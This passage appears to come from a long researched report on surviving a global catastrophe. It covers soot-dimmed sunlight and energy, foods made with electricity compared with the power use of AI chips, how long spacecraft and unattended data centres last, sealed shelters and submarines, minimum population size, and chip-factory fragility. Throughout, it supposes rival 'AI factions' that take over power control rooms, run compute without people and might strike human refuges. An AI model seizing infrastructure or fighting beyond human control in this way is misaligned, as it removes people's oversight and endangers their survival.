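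These figures cover only the change in climate. A nuclear war would also destroy power lines and plants, and the Nuclear Threat Initiative's *Cascading Disasters, Systemic Risks, and Nuclear War* warns that even a limited exchange could bring down power and water systems far from the explosions. In such places the electricity would fail on the first day, long before any harvest did. But people could not restore the sunlight, whereas they could repair a grid within months or years if they had food and parts.

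### If the world ran on sun and wind

Dimmer sunlight would barely reduce today's power supply because so little of it depends on the weather. Varne and colleagues calculate that the present energy system as a whole would lose only about 4% of its energy, while a future system that runs almost entirely on renewable sources would lose 59% in the first year.

About 153 exajoules a year would remain (an exajoule is a billion billion joules). Heating and cooling buildings now takes 51 exajoules, the food system 95 and water 17, a total of 163. There would be too little energy for people's basic needs even if every computer were off.

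So AI factions that relied on solar power would have a strong reason of their own to keep the sky clear, particularly if their panels were in the north, but factions that ran on nuclear, geothermal or gas power would not.

### Feeding one person or running one chip

Data centres used 485 terawatt-hours in 2025, which is an average of about 55 gigawatts, or around 1.5% of the world's electricity. The soot would cut the world's supply by ten times that amount, but the remaining electricity would still be more than fifty times what data centres use. Whether they got enough would depend on who controlled the power.

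People could use the same power to make food. Some bacteria grow on hydrogen and carbon dioxide, without sunlight or soil, and can be dried into an edible, protein-rich powder. Electricity can supply the hydrogen by splitting water. Varne and colleagues estimate that feeding everyone this way would take 6.5 terawatts, or about 830 watts for each of 7.8 billion people. The paper gives the unit as terawatt-hours, but the figure makes sense only as a continuous supply.

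A person eating 2,100 kilocalories a day takes in energy at a rate of about 100 watts, so about 12% of the electricity ends up as food:

100 watts ÷ 0.12 ≈ 830 watts

Nvidia's H100, the accelerator on which Meta trained Llama 3, draws up to 700 watts by itself and about 1,400 with its share of the server and cooling. That much electricity could feed one or two people. A cluster of 100,000 chips would use enough to feed 170,000 people, about the population of a small city.

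The world's data centres use enough electricity to feed 66 million people in this way, or less than 1% of humanity. If the IEA's projection for 2030 is right, that number will rise to about 130 million. At that scale, data centres would deprive many people of food but would not be the main cause of the famine. That would change if the AI industry grew very fast. Feeding today's 8.2 billion people on hydrogen would take about 6.8 terawatts, nearly twice the world's electricity supply. If data centres doubled their consumption every year, they would reach that figure in seven years.

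### What else people could eat

Hydrogen protein is one of the more power-hungry options. Converting Varne and colleagues' figures to a single person gives the following:

| Food | Continuous energy to feed one person |
|---|---|
| Fat made from petroleum wax | 10–15 W of electricity and about 450 W of fuel |
| Protein from bacteria fed on natural gas | About 115 W of electricity and several hundred watts of gas |
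| Mushrooms | About 200 W of electricity |
| Seaweed | About 450 W, mostly heat for drying |
| Protein from bacteria fed on hydrogen | About 830 W of electricity |
| Spirulina algae under lamps | 900–3,100 W of electricity |
| Vegetables under lamps | About 25,000 W of electricity |

Growing vegetables indoors under lamps would be impractical because each person's vegetables would take as much electricity as 18 H100 GPUs with their cooling.

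Sugar from wood and straw isn't in the table, but could be among the best options. Paper mills and breweries could be converted to break down plant fibre into sugar and burn the leftovers to generate some of their own electricity. Bacteria fed on natural gas need little electricity, but feeding everyone on them would take about as much gas as the world now burns. They would compete for gas with the turbines that supply many data centres.

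Much of this research comes from the Alliance to Feed the Earth in Disasters (ALLFED), which promotes such "resilient foods" and helped fund the energy study. Its researchers calculated in 2024 that seaweed farms in tropical waters could expand within 9 to 14 months to produce the equivalent of 45% of global food demand. Part of that would have to be used as animal feed and fuel, because seaweed contains too much iodine for people to live on it. Hydrogen protein would take longer to scale up. An earlier study estimated that it could meet 3 to 10% of the world's protein needs after a year of building factories around the clock.

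Farmers could also move cold-tolerant crops towards the equator, plant more land and put up simple greenhouses. ALLFED's modelling suggests that all these measures together could feed everyone even with 150 million tonnes of soot, provided governments rationed food, took most of it away from livestock and kept trading. The Rutgers team, which left out the new foods and trade, found that most countries could keep less than a quarter of their people alive to the end of the second year.

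The outcome would probably lie between the two. The Rutgers team worries most about timing, because they doubt that people could make all the changes before the stored food ran out. Seaweed farms need rope and boats, and a converted paper mill needs engineers, chemicals and a working grid. International trade needs ports, fuel and governments willing to export food while their own citizens are hungry. Even the optimistic calculations depend on people still controlling the factories and the power supply, which they might not after a war between AI factions.

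## How long can machines work with nobody to repair them?

A machine built to run without maintenance can work for decades. Without staff, an ordinary data centre would probably stop within a few years, even with steady electricity, and a power grid would probably fail within days.

### Voyager 1 after 49 years

The best evidence comes from spacecraft, because engineers can almost never visit one to fix it. NASA launched Voyager 1 in 1977 for a mission of about five years, and parts of it still work.

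Voyager 1 stopped sending readable data on 14 November 2023. Engineers traced the fault to one memory chip in the computer that packages measurements for transmission, according to NASA JPL's *NASA’s Voyager 1 Resumes Sending Engineering Updates to Earth* (2024). The chip held about 3% of that computer's memory, including some of its program. Nobody could replace the chip, so the engineers moved that code to other parts of the memory. No free space was big enough for all of it, so they split it into pieces and corrected every reference to the old locations. Each command took 22.5 hours to reach the spacecraft, and the reply took just as long. They sent the first piece in April 2024, and the remaining instruments were all working again by June.

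Voyager 1 gets its electricity from the heat of decaying plutonium. Its generators supplied about 470 watts at launch. They now produce under half of that, according to Universe Today's *Another Instrument Shut Down on Voyager 1 to Extend its Interstellar Mission*, and lose about 4 watts a year. In April 2026 NASA switched off another instrument, which left two of the original ten running. In September, engineers switched from three devices that help keep the spacecraft warm to three that use less power. They had to switch all three at once to keep the heat properly distributed. NASA JPL's *NASA’s Voyager 1 Conserves Power, Resolves Brief Communications Pause* (2026) explains that without this change, NASA might have had to turn off another instrument in summer 2027.

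Voyager 1's radio signal disappeared in October 2026 and returned 48 hours later, before anyone had sent a command to fix it. One group of thrusters had gone offline, and the onboard computers had automatically switched to the backups, as they do when they detect a fault. On 14 November the data stopped again, although the radio signal still arrived. *Voyager 1 Communication Fails Right as It Hits a Full Light-Day* (Tangermann, 2026) reports that nothing had changed by 27 November.

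Joe Westlake, who directs the NASA division that operates Voyager 1, is more worried about the spacecraft's fuel system than its power supply. He told Foust (2026), in *Light-day journey*, that a diaphragm in a fuel tank is breaking up and the debris could disable the thrusters. Without thrusters, the spacecraft can't keep its antenna pointed at Earth.

### Rovers, a helicopter and a camera at Jupiter

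Other spacecraft have also outlasted their plans by a wide margin.

| Spacecraft | Planned life | Actual life | Reason it ended |
|---|---|---|---|
| Voyager 1 | About 5 years | 49 years so far | Still flying |
| Terra, an Earth satellite | 6 years | Nearly 27 years | Ageing systems and a drifting orbit |
| Opportunity, a Mars rover | 90 Martian days | 14 years | Dust storm |
| Curiosity, a Mars rover | About 2 years | 14 years so far | Still working |
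| Ingenuity, a Mars helicopter | 30 days | Nearly 3 years | Broken rotor |

The Mars rover Opportunity ran on solar panels, which the wind occasionally cleaned. In June 2018 a dust storm covered Mars and blocked the sunlight. NASA sent more than a thousand commands over the following months and got no answer. The rover Curiosity kept working through the same storm because it runs on plutonium. It also carries two identical computers, and when the first developed a memory fault in 2013, engineers switched to the second. Both computers use a radiation-hardened version of a 1997 desktop chip.

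The Mars helicopter Ingenuity is the best evidence that ordinary chips can last too. Its main processor, a Qualcomm chip made for mobile phones, survived nearly three years of nights as cold as −90 °C with the help of heaters. Ingenuity made 72 flights instead of the planned five before a rough landing in January 2024 broke its rotor blades. But it spent only a little over two hours in the air, so its processor did far less heavy computing than a data centre's chips do in a day.

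Juno, which has orbited Jupiter since 2016, passes through some of the strongest radiation in the solar system. Its most important electronics sit in a titanium box with walls about a centimetre thick, but its camera has to sit outside. By late 2023, radiation damage was ruining nearly every picture the camera took, and engineers suspected a voltage regulator in its power supply. They turned the camera's heater up as far as it would go, because warmth can undo some radiation damage, and the pictures recovered in time for a close pass of the moon Io. After further orbits, the pictures became noisy again.

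Cold can limit how long a lander works on the Moon. A lunar night lasts about two weeks and can be colder than −170 °C, and solar panels produce no power then to run a heater. India's Vikram lander in 2023 and the American Blue Ghost in 2025 each worked for one lunar day and never restarted. Japan's SLIM survived three nights in 2024 although its engineers had not designed it to survive any. China's Chang'e 4 has lasted for years with small radioactive heaters.

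Most of what keeps spacecraft alive is missing from AI hardware:

| Practice | Spacecraft | AI data centre |
|---|---|---|
| Low power | 470 watts for all of Voyager 1 at launch | Up to 1,800 watts for one Nvidia Rubin GPU |
| Slow, old chips | Curiosity's 1997 design | The newest and fastest available |
| Spare units | Second computers, backup thrusters | Spare servers and pumps, which technicians replenish |
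| Shielding | Juno's titanium box | Only the building |
| Heaters | Electric or radioactive | The servers' own heat, while they have power |
| Testing | Years, including in vacuum chambers | Much shorter, because buyers want the latest chips |

These practices are less reliable than the famous missions suggest. People remember Voyager and Opportunity because they lasted, while many other spacecraft failed within weeks of launch or crashed on landing. But none of the three finished missions in the first table ended because a processor wore out.

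### The people behind the spacecraft

Nobody has been able to repair Voyager 1 by hand since its launch in 1977, but engineers on Earth have kept it working remotely. They found a failed memory chip, planned a heater swap and decided years ago in which order to shut down the instruments. The spacecraft's automatic response to a fault is mostly to enter a stable state, which gives the engineers time to think. According to Foust, keeping the two Voyagers running costs NASA about 5 to 7 million dollars a year.

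An AI faction might be able to do that thinking itself. Rewriting a program to work around a dead chip doesn't require hands, and an AI on board wouldn't have to wait two days for each reply. Spacecraft lifetimes are therefore a rough guide to how long well-designed machines can last when something intelligent looks after them but can't touch them. Software can switch to a spare, reroute power or warm a part, but it can't repair a crumbling diaphragm.

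### AI computers in orbit

Companies now want to put AI hardware where nobody can repair it. In November 2025, the startup Starcloud launched a satellite carrying an H100 chip. In February 2026, SpaceX applied for permission to launch up to a million data-centre satellites. According to van Berkel, Elon Musk had said such satellites would have "no ongoing operational or maintenance needs".

Satellites in low orbits last about five years and then burn up in the atmosphere. To keep a million of them working, SpaceX would have to launch 200,000 replacements a year, or about 550 a day. The system would depend on factories and rockets on the ground rather than repair crews in orbit.

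For now, heat and energy limit orbital computing more than broken parts do. The small Chinese satellite BUPT-1 carried two Raspberry Pi computers and two AI accelerators, all ordinary commercial parts, and Li and colleagues logged their behaviour for about four months. One accelerator could run at full load for nine hours before the satellite's surface reached its limit of 30 °C. With both running, the surface reached that limit in about 40 minutes, because both accelerators shed their heat through it. The operating system stopped the first task soon afterwards, and the satellite cut power to the second accelerator after 110 minutes.

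The battery set another limit. In normal operation the satellite used about 16% of its battery's charge on average, but several days of continuous computing raised this to 35%, above the design limit of 30%. Such heavy computing wears out the battery faster, and nobody can replace it. Raising the average from 25% to 30% would shorten the battery's life by roughly a quarter.

Li and colleagues saw no radiation errors, which fits Google's estimate from its proton tests that such errors are rare in low orbits. But the trial ran only four small boards for four months, so it is weak evidence of what would happen over five years.

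Software can cope with some of these interruptions. Some requests needed several minutes of work, but a small AI model that analyses pictures heated its device from 45 °C to the 55 °C shutdown point in 48 seconds. Li and colleagues wrote a program that saves partial results and resumes after each shutdown. In orbit it completed most requests, while the ordinary software completed none.

Larger orbital data centres would need regular servicing. *Operations, Maintenance, and Industrial Scaling of MW-Class Orbital Data Centers* (Turyshev, 2026) models a 1-megawatt cluster with about 200 replaceable computer modules. The cluster would need about 70 repairs a year for failed or worn-out parts, or about one every five days. Planned upgrades would add more than 320 operations, though operators could skip those and accept older hardware. Robots would do the work, and around 6.6 tonnes of supplies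 would come from Earth each year. These figures come from assumed failure rates, since nobody has built such a cluster.

Another approach is to leave out the parts that break. *Reduced-Mass Orbital AI Inference via Integrated Solar, Compute, and Radiator Panels* (Gaalema, Indyk and Staley, 2026) proposes a satellite, so far only a design, made of thousands of flat panels, each with solar cells on the front, chips in the middle and a radiator on the back. A little water evaporates at the chips and condenses elsewhere in the panel, which spreads the heat without a pump. The chips would run at about 40 °C, compared with an estimated 85 to 90 °C for a Rubin GPU on the ground, and cooler chips generally last longer.

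### How fast an unattended data centre loses its chips

Suppose the technicians leave a data centre on Earth and the electricity stays on. Failures in Meta's Llama 3 cluster came at a rate of about 9% a year. If that rate stays constant and nobody replaces anything, the share of accelerators still working after t years is

e^(−0.09t)

That leaves 64% of accelerators working after five years and 41% after ten. A faction could run a finished model on the working accelerators for a long time, provided its software worked around the failed ones. If a server needed all eight of its accelerators to work, only 3% of servers would still be usable after five years.

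The real rate could be lower, since some of Meta's failures may not have been permanent. Microsoft's undersea servers failed far less often, at about 0.3% a year, and at that rate 97% would last ten years. But they were new when submerged and weren't AI accelerators. *Could Underwater Data Centers Pose a Risk to AI Treaty Verification?* (2026) predicts that failures in sealed centres will add up over longer periods.

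The failure rate could also rise with age. *Carbon and Reliability-Aware Computing for Heterogeneous Data Centers* (2025) rejects the usual assumption of a constant rate and attributes hardware failures mainly to accumulated wear, which heavy use speeds up. If that is right, the ten-year figure of 41% is too optimistic for accelerators that run at full load.

### Pumps, power supplies and networks

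How long the site lasts would probably depend on the parts that many accelerators share, such as cooling pumps. Losing one accelerator out of 100,000 hardly matters, but a failed pump can stop everything it cools within minutes.

*Data Center Life Cycle Co-Design Optimization* (2026) uses typical times between failures of 50,000 hours for a pump, 100,000 for the electronic drive that controls its speed and 200,000 for a valve. A cooling loop that needs one of each fails about every 28,600 hours, or 3.3 years. If technicians fix each failure in eight hours, the loop is down for about two and a half hours a year, but if nobody can repair it, the first failure stops it permanently.

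The benefit of spare cooling loops depends on how the site uses them. The table assumes that loops fail independently and at a constant rate, and that any one loop can cool the whole site.

| Equipment, never repaired | Working after 5 years | Working after 10 years |
|---|---|---|
| Accelerators (share of the total) | 64% | 41% |
| One cooling loop (chance) | 22% | 5% |
| At least one of four loops, all running (chance) | 62% | 17% |
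| At least one of four loops, three kept off until needed (chance) | 93% | 63% |

Running four loops at once wears them all out at the same time, so it is much better to keep three switched off until they are needed, as spacecraft do with backup thrusters and computers. The last row is a best case, because a spare pump may deteriorate while idle or fail to start at once after eight years of standing still.

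Some failures would also affect every loop at once. *Data Center Life Cycle Co-Design Optimization* lists a central electrical fault, a broken cooling tower and problems with cooling-water chemistry. Technicians normally test and treat the water, which can otherwise corrode pipes or grow slime that blocks them.

The power supply and the network have similar weak points. After a circuit breaker trips, someone may need to find the fault and reset the breaker by hand. Backup batteries usually last 5 to 15 years, depending on type. A failed network switch can cut off a whole group of working accelerators.

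*A Monte-Carlo Approach to Lifespan Failure Performance Analysis of the Network Fabric* (2014) studied unstaffed, container-sized data centres for remote places where nobody could come quickly to fix them. It warns that a power or cooling failure could stop the whole operation, but assumes both systems are reliable and models only servers, switches and links. That was reasonable for its purpose, but it leaves out power and cooling, the parts most likely to matter here.

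As a rough guess, an ordinary site left alone would lose its cooling or its internal power supply within one to three years, while over three quarters of its accelerators still worked. A faction that expected to lose its technicians could make its site last longer by using fewer chips at lower power, storing spares and choosing a cooling system with few moving parts. Microsoft's cylinder worked untouched for 25 months, so two years is possible for a small site designed to run without repairs. Robots that could change a pump would keep a site running much longer.

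### The grid would fail first

All of this assumes that electricity keeps arriving, which is the weakest assumption. A grid has to match supply to demand every second. Automatic controls handle small changes well, but people arrange fuel deliveries, bring new plants online and repair broken lines. A gas plant stops when the pressure in its pipeline drops. A coal plant may have weeks of fuel in its yard but needs workers and machines to move it. Nuclear reactors shut down automatically after many kinds of fault and stay off until operators restart them.

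No large modern grid has ever lost all its staff, but a blackout in August 2003 showed what can happen when operators miss faults. Alarm software failed in an Ohio control room, so the operators didn't notice that power lines were touching overgrown trees and switching off. About two hours later, the failures spread and some 50 million people in the United States and Canada lost power. An unattended grid might keep running for a quiet day or two, and one fed mainly by hydroelectric dams might last for weeks. After a complete blackout, people would have to restart the power stations in a careful sequence.

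AI factions could take over the control rooms remotely and might run them better than people do. They would still need something to deliver fuel, cut trees and replace burnt-out transformers.

The backup batteries and diesel generators that *Compute at Scale* (2023) describes would not power a site for long after the grid failed. The batteries typically last for minutes and the diesel for one to three days, because they are meant to keep the site running only until somebody repairs the grid or brings more fuel. A site with its own solar panels and enough batteries could avoid this problem. The panels can last 25 years or more, but the inverters that convert their current for the servers usually need replacing after 10 to 15 years.

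## How long can people live sealed off from a ruined environment?

Four people at a time have lived for a year in a sealed building that recycled all their air and water. With stored food, spare parts and a nuclear reactor, a hundred people could probably last five years and perhaps ten. Most existing shelters hold less than a year's worth of food.

Like a data centre with power and cooling, people in a shelter can ignore the weather outside until something they need runs out.

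### What one person needs each day

NASA's *Life Support Baseline Values and Assumptions Document* (2018) gives the daily needs of an 82-kilogram astronaut who exercises. The table uses its figures, except for food, and shows what 100 people would need for ten years if they recycled nothing.

| Need | One person, one day | 100 people, ten years |
|---|---|---|
| Dry food | 0.7 kg | 255 tonnes |
| Oxygen | 0.82 kg | 300 tonnes |
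| Water for drinking and preparing food | 2.5 kg | 910 tonnes |
| Removal of carbon dioxide | 1.04 kg | 380 tonnes |
| Removal of body heat | 12 megajoules | 14 kilowatts, continuously |

The 0.7 kilograms of food lies between two other figures. The National Space Society's *Regenerative Life Support* gives 0.62, reproduced from 1990 design figures, and NASA's newer values imply roughly 0.8. Washing takes far more water than drinking. In the 1990 figures, each person needs 31 kilograms of supplies a day, more than 80% of it water for showers, laundry, dishes and similar uses.

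In a sealed room, carbon dioxide becomes a problem before the lack of oxygen does. One person in a medium-sized room, with 50 cubic metres of air, raises the carbon dioxide level by about 1.1 percentage points a day. The level would pass the limit of about 0.4% given in NASA's *Environmental Control & Life Support System (ECLSS)* (2023) within eight hours. After four and a half days it would reach 5%, enough to cause headaches and breathlessness, while oxygen would still be above 15%.

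The simplest way to remove exhaled carbon dioxide is with canisters of lithium hydroxide, which absorb the gas but work only once. NASA (2023) allows 1.75 kilograms of canisters per person per day, so 100 people would use about 640 tonnes in ten years, two and a half times the weight of their food. For a stay that long, they would need reusable equipment that releases the gas outside.

Many shelters avoid this problem by drawing in outside air through filters. That works against radioactive dust and soot, but not against carbon monoxide or a lack of oxygen.

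### The missing oxygen in Biosphere 2

In September 1991, eight people moved into Biosphere 2, a sealed glass complex in the Arizona desert with a farm, a small rainforest and a miniature ocean. They stayed for two years and grew about four fifths of their food. But over the first 16 months, oxygen fell from about 21% to about 14%. Because the site is well above sea level, this was like living at an altitude of more than 4,000 metres. Jane Poynter, one of the crew, said they dragged themselves around and woke at night gasping for air, according to a Macmillan biology textbook.

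According to the textbook, about 7 tonnes of oxygen disappeared within a few months, enough for six people to breathe for six months. That comparison must be wrong, because at NASA's rate 7 tonnes would last six people almost four years. The crew could not have breathed that much in a few months, so something else was consuming it.

Scientists from Columbia University found that the culprits were microbes in the soil. The builders had filled the farm with rich compost, and as the microbes broke it down, they used oxygen and gave off carbon dioxide. Plants could have turned that gas back into oxygen, but much of it never reached them because the bare concrete inside the building absorbed it:

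Ca(OH)₂ + CO₂ → CaCO₃ + H₂O

Each molecule of carbon dioxide that turned into calcium carbonate took two atoms of oxygen out of the air. The crew planted fast-growing morning glory vines in every spare patch of soil, but eventually the operators had to pump in oxygen from outside.

Mark Nelson, another member of the crew, and his colleagues attribute the instability of sealed ecosystems to their small size. Earth's huge stores of air, water and soil slow the effects of a disturbance. Biosphere 2 enclosed only about 180,000 cubic metres, and BIOS-3, an earlier Soviet facility, 315. An imbalance that would take centuries to matter on Earth could make a crew in such a facility ill within months.

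### A year in Lunar Palace 1

Researchers at Beihang University in Beijing did much better in a far smaller building. Fu, Liu and colleagues (2024) describe 370 days in Lunar Palace 1, a sealed facility of about 500 cubic metres. Two groups of four volunteers took turns, the first for 60 days, the second for 200 and the first again for 110. They grew 35 kinds of plants on 120 square metres under lamps and raised mealworms for protein. Microbes broke down about two thirds of the solid waste, returning its carbon to the air for the plants.

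The plants supplied all the oxygen, and the system recycled all the water and produced 73% of the food by dry weight. The rest of the food and all the electricity came from outside. The researchers report an overall recycling rate of 98.2%, but that figure is by weight, and most of the weight was water.

The oxygen stayed between 20.1 and 21.5%. Carbon dioxide varied more, and briefly rose slightly above NASA's 0.4% limit. The air normally held just over a kilogram of carbon dioxide, which four people breathe out in about six and a half hours, so the plants could not stop absorbing it for long. When the researchers cut the power for up to four hours, carbon dioxide rose by 250 to 310 parts per million an hour, which would have become an emergency over several days. It took 12 to 24 hours to settle after the lights came back on.

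The International Space Station recycles water with machinery instead of plants. Dehumidifiers collect moisture from breath and sweat, and a still recovers water from urine. NASA announced in 2023 that the system had recovered 98% of the crew's water with the help of a new unit that extracts water from the brine left in the still. At that rate, the 910 tonnes in the table would fall to 18.

That August, a leak alarm shut down the brine unit. *Brine Processor Assembly 2023-24* reports that the crew opened it and found no leak, only corrosion on the sensor. The crew can fix such a fault with help and spare parts from the ground. The station also gets nearly all its food from Earth, so even its crew of about seven could not last long without cargo ships.

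### Ten years of food, stored or grown

The 255 tonnes of food for 100 people would fit into about ten large shipping containers. Dry grain and beans keep for 20 to 30 years if sealed well, although some vitamins break down sooner.

If the shelter matched Lunar Palace 1, about 3,000 square metres of plants would supply less than three-quarters of the food, and the rest would have to come from storage. Efficient lamps of similar brightness would use roughly 5 kilowatts per person, or 500 kilowatts in all. The 25 kilowatts given earlier was for vegetables, which yield much less food energy than wheat. Generating 500 kilowatts for ten years would take almost 10,000 tonnes of diesel, so a shelter without a reactor or another lasting source of power would do better to store food than the fuel to grow it.

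Plants make oxygen and absorb carbon dioxide, but machines can do both with less power. Life support on the space station uses 5.3 kilowatts, according to NASA, about as much as four H100 chips with their servers and cooling. That is close to 0.9 kilowatts per person for a crew of six, so 100 people would need some 90 kilowatts. A diesel generator of that size would consume about 20 times as much oxygen as the people, so it would need air from outside.

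Stored food is therefore the better choice for a ten-year stay, but a group that expected to stay sealed in for generations would have to grow its own. Either way, power will probably be harder to supply than food.

### Submarines

A nuclear submarine's reactor can run for 15 years or more without new fuel. The submarine makes oxygen and fresh water from seawater, which also carries away its heat. In *Aquatic refuges for surviving a global catastrophe* (2017), Turchin and Green propose using nuclear submarines as refuges. The longest known stay underwater at the time was only about three months, mainly because crews ran out of food.

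Turchin and Green calculate how long supplies would last on an American Ohio-class submarine if they replaced its 24 missiles, which weigh 59 tonnes each. At 5 kilograms per person per day, including clothes, medicine and spare parts, the 1,416 tonnes would last the crew of 155 for five years. The same weight of dry food alone would last them 36 years.

The submarine would fail long before that. Seawater corrodes the hull, marine life grows on it, and a major repair may require a dock. Turchin and Green estimate that it could last about five years without an overhaul. They suggest carrying metal 3-D printers and more spare parts, and keeping the submarine nearly still to reduce wear.

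Five years is still longer than the one to three years that an ordinary data centre might last without staff, but the submarine has a repair crew on board.

### Bunkers

*How much could refuges help us recover from a global catastrophe?* (Beckstead, 2015) reviews existing shelters. Switzerland has enough shelter space for its whole population, which is unusual compared with the other entries in the paper's table.

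| Shelter | People | Time | What limits it |
|---|---|---|---|
| Swiss public bunkers | Over 8 million places | 4.5 months | Food |
| Vivos, a private American company | 6,000 places planned | 1 year | Food |
| Radius Engineering, another private company | 8–200 per shelter | 6 months to 5 years, by its own account | Supplies |
| Ohio-class submarine, as now used | 155 | About 3 months | Food |
| Ohio-class submarine, converted | 155 | About 5 years | Repairs |
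| Lunar Palace 1 | 4 | 370 days, tested | Electricity and some food from outside |

Any of these could outlast the worst two weeks of fallout, but not the ten years or more that sunlight might take to recover from 150 million tonnes of soot. The air outside would still be breathable during those years, so people would need stored food much more than a sealed shelter, and they could go out to gather seaweed or plant hardy crops near the equator.

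Heat makes bunkers harder to run. A hundred people give off 14 kilowatts, and their equipment adds more. *Isolated Refuges for Surviving Global Catastrophes* (Baum, Denkenberger and Haqq-Misra, 2015) discusses sending this heat to the surface or into rock or groundwater, or building the refuge inside a glacier. Digging deeper for protection makes cooling harder, because rock warms by about 25 °C per kilometre of depth. On a planet that industrial waste heat had warmed by 10 °C, shallow rock would eventually warm by about as much, and releasing heat at the surface would work poorly on humid days.

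### Are refuges worth building?

The economist Robin Hanson argued in 2008 that a refuge for as few as 100 people could decide whether humanity survived some disasters. The philosopher Karim Jebari later proposed underground refuges with people always inside, because a disaster might leave no time to reach them. Baum and colleagues think the best refuge would need nothing from the Earth's surface.

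Beckstead thinks few disasters would make a refuge matter, because the people inside would have to survive and then be able to help civilization recover when survivors elsewhere couldn't. Most disasters would either leave plenty of survivors outside or kill the people in the refuge too. More than 100 largely uncontacted peoples already live in isolation, and a group that seized a grain store might last as long as one in a purpose-built bunker. He sees more promise in a refuge's ability to keep food, tools and skilled people together when society has collapsed.

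Turchin and Green reply that Beckstead underestimates engineered pandemics and radioactive contamination, which new technology could make more likely. But they claim only a 1 to 10% chance that submarines would save humanity in a given disaster, and they agree that refuges are useless if the biosphere takes longer than 10 to 50 years to recover. Industrial heating is such a case, because a faction that kept expanding would keep adding heat, and people in a refuge could never safely leave.

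Islands are a cheaper option because people there can live and farm in the open. Turchin and Green's *Islands as refuges for surviving global catastrophes* considers remote islands, some of which already have research bases, but islands depend on the same air and sunlight as everywhere else. The New Zealand researchers Matt Boyd and Nick Wilson compared how island countries would fare if sunlight were dimmed, and ranked Australia and New Zealand among the most promising. Both export a lot of food, and the surrounding ocean would reduce the cooling. But their farms run on imported fuel and machinery, so they could lose much of their advantage if trade stopped.

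A refuge from disease may not need to be an island. Terra Daily's *How will humans survive a global catastrophe?* (2022) reports on an analysis by Baum and a colleague of how China and Western Australia kept most of their people safe from COVID-19 for two years. Their strict border controls could do little against heat or dirty air, however.

### Would AI factions leave a refuge alone?

Beckstead expects refuges to fail against a hostile superintelligence because it could find and destroy them, and Turchin and Green agree. Their argument depends on the superintelligence wanting to do so, but factions fighting one another might have no reason to hunt for a hundred people underground.

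They might still attack a refuge by mistake. A missile submarine is a weapon no matter who is inside. A sealed bunker that used 90 kilowatts for life support and 500 for lamps would give off more than twice as much heat as Microsoft's undersea data centre. A faction looking for its enemy's computers could easily mistake the bunker for a data centre.

Baum and colleagues recommend secrecy, mainly to protect the refuge from other survivors. Turchin and Green would instead mark a refuge submarine as harmless with yellow paint and a sound signal that could be switched off. The safer choice depends on whether the factions would respect the signal, which nobody can test beforehand.

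### How few people are enough?

A very small group gradually becomes inbred. If a population stays at N breeding adults, with equal numbers of men and women who pair at random, the average level of inbreeding after t generations is about

1 − (1 − 1/(2N))ᵗ

In a sealed group of 50 adults, the average child would be as inbred as a child of first cousins after six or seven generations, or about 170 years. This would take 20 generations with 155 adults and about 65 with 500. Turchin and Green report that children of first cousins have a 4 to 5% risk of birth defects, compared with the usual 3% or so, which a population could survive. A group that grew quickly would become inbred much more slowly.

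Ecologists often use the rule of thumb that a population needs 50 breeding individuals to survive a short crisis and 500 to remain adaptable in the long run. Turchin and Green cite evidence that about 70 people founded the populations of Polynesia and the Americas. Such genetic estimates count only people who passed on their genes, so the real groups were probably larger.

The balance of men and women matters as much as the total. The effective number of breeding adults is

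4 × men × women ÷ (men + women)

A submarine crew of 150 men and 5 women would lose genetic diversity about as fast as a group of only 19 people split evenly between the sexes. Frozen sperm and eggs could add diversity, but only if someone kept them cold and knew how to use them.

Maintaining technology takes far more people than avoiding inbreeding does. Hanson thought that 100 survivors could not support an industrial society, and perhaps not even a farming one, so they might have to start by hunting and gathering. Their machines would soon break down, and books about running a chip factory would be little use. He suggested including hunter-gatherers and subsistence farmers in the refuge. Beckstead replied that many such people would probably survive outside it, though a famine could kill them too.

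### Sheltering everyone

A refuge for 100 people could preserve humanity but would leave out more than 99.999% of the people alive today. Ten years of food for all 8.2 billion would weigh about 21 billion tonnes, equal to roughly seven years of the world's grain harvest. The world usually has less than four months' worth of grain in store.

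## Would the factories that make chips survive what chips survive?

Chip factories probably would not survive the conditions that chips can. A finished chip can survive a dose of radiation that would kill a person, or decades in a sealed bag, but the factory that made it can lose a month of production to a power cut of a few days. Chipmakers have recovered from earthquakes, a deep freeze, a fire and the loss of nearly a third of the world's helium supply, but each time most of the industry was undamaged and could help.

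### Why a chip is harder to make than to run

A factory builds chips in layers on a wafer, a disc of silicon usually 30 centimetres wide. Machines coat the wafer with a light-sensitive film, print a pattern on the film, etch the pattern into the material below, wash the wafer and start on the next layer. An advanced chip takes roughly a thousand steps over about three months, and nearly all of them have to succeed. If each step spoiled 0.1% of the chips, only 37% (0.999¹⁰⁰⁰) would be good at the end.

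A finished chip sits in a closed package, but during manufacture its circuits are exposed, and a speck of dust can ruin them. If fatal defects land at random, the share of good chips is

e^(−A × D)

where A is the chip's area and D is the number of defects per square centimetre.

| Defects per cm² | Good chips: simple controller (0.1 cm²) | Good chips: AI accelerator (8 cm²) |
|---|---|---|
| 0.1 | 99% | 45% |
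| 1 | 90% | 0.03% |

Chipmakers salvage many flawed accelerators by switching off the faulty sections, so the real figures are better than these. Still, a factory with ten times the usual defects could keep making controllers for pumps and robots but almost no AI chips.

Temperature matters because silicon expands when it warms. Warming a wafer by one degree makes it nearly 800 nanometres wider, while the layers of an advanced chip have to line up to within two or three nanometres. Printing machines correct for most of the expansion, but they also keep their own temperature steady to a small fraction of a degree. Clean rooms at NXP, which makes chips for cars, keep their temperature within one degree, and its engineers look for particles a thousandth as wide as a hair. Factories also control humidity, shield their printing machines from vibrations as faint as footsteps, and rinse wafers in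 water with impurities of only a few parts per trillion.

Chip factories also need uninterrupted power, gas and water. According to NXP, losing any of them for even a fraction of a second makes the factory pause and recheck all its equipment and wafers.

### Earthquakes in Taiwan

On 21 September 1999, a magnitude 7.6 earthquake struck Taiwan. The water, ventilation and power systems inside TSMC's factories withstood it, but the quake wrecked a substation in central Taiwan, and full power did not return until the fifth day. TSMC (1999) estimated that it had to scrap 28,000 wafers.

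Semiconductor Digest puts TSMC's production at 90% of normal by day 8, which is probably a little too early. TSMC announced that day that 90% of its machines were ready for use and that it expected wafer flow to reach 80% by the end of the month. The chief of UMC, TSMC's neighbour, told the Taipei Times (1999) that UMC needed 11 days to recover and would have needed fewer without the blackout. UMC's *Return to Production for 90% of Fab Equipment* (1999) attributes a 25% drop in September's revenue to the power loss.

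The earthquake of April 2024 was nearly as strong, at magnitude 7.2, but TSMC's factories kept their power. Chen and Lin report that more than 70% of the equipment had recovered within 10 hours, and TrendForce's *TSMC to Recognize NTD 3 Billion Earthquake Loss* (2024) reports that every factory was back to normal within three days. Better-anchored machines and a more distant epicentre probably helped too, but the contrast supports UMC's complaint about the blackout.

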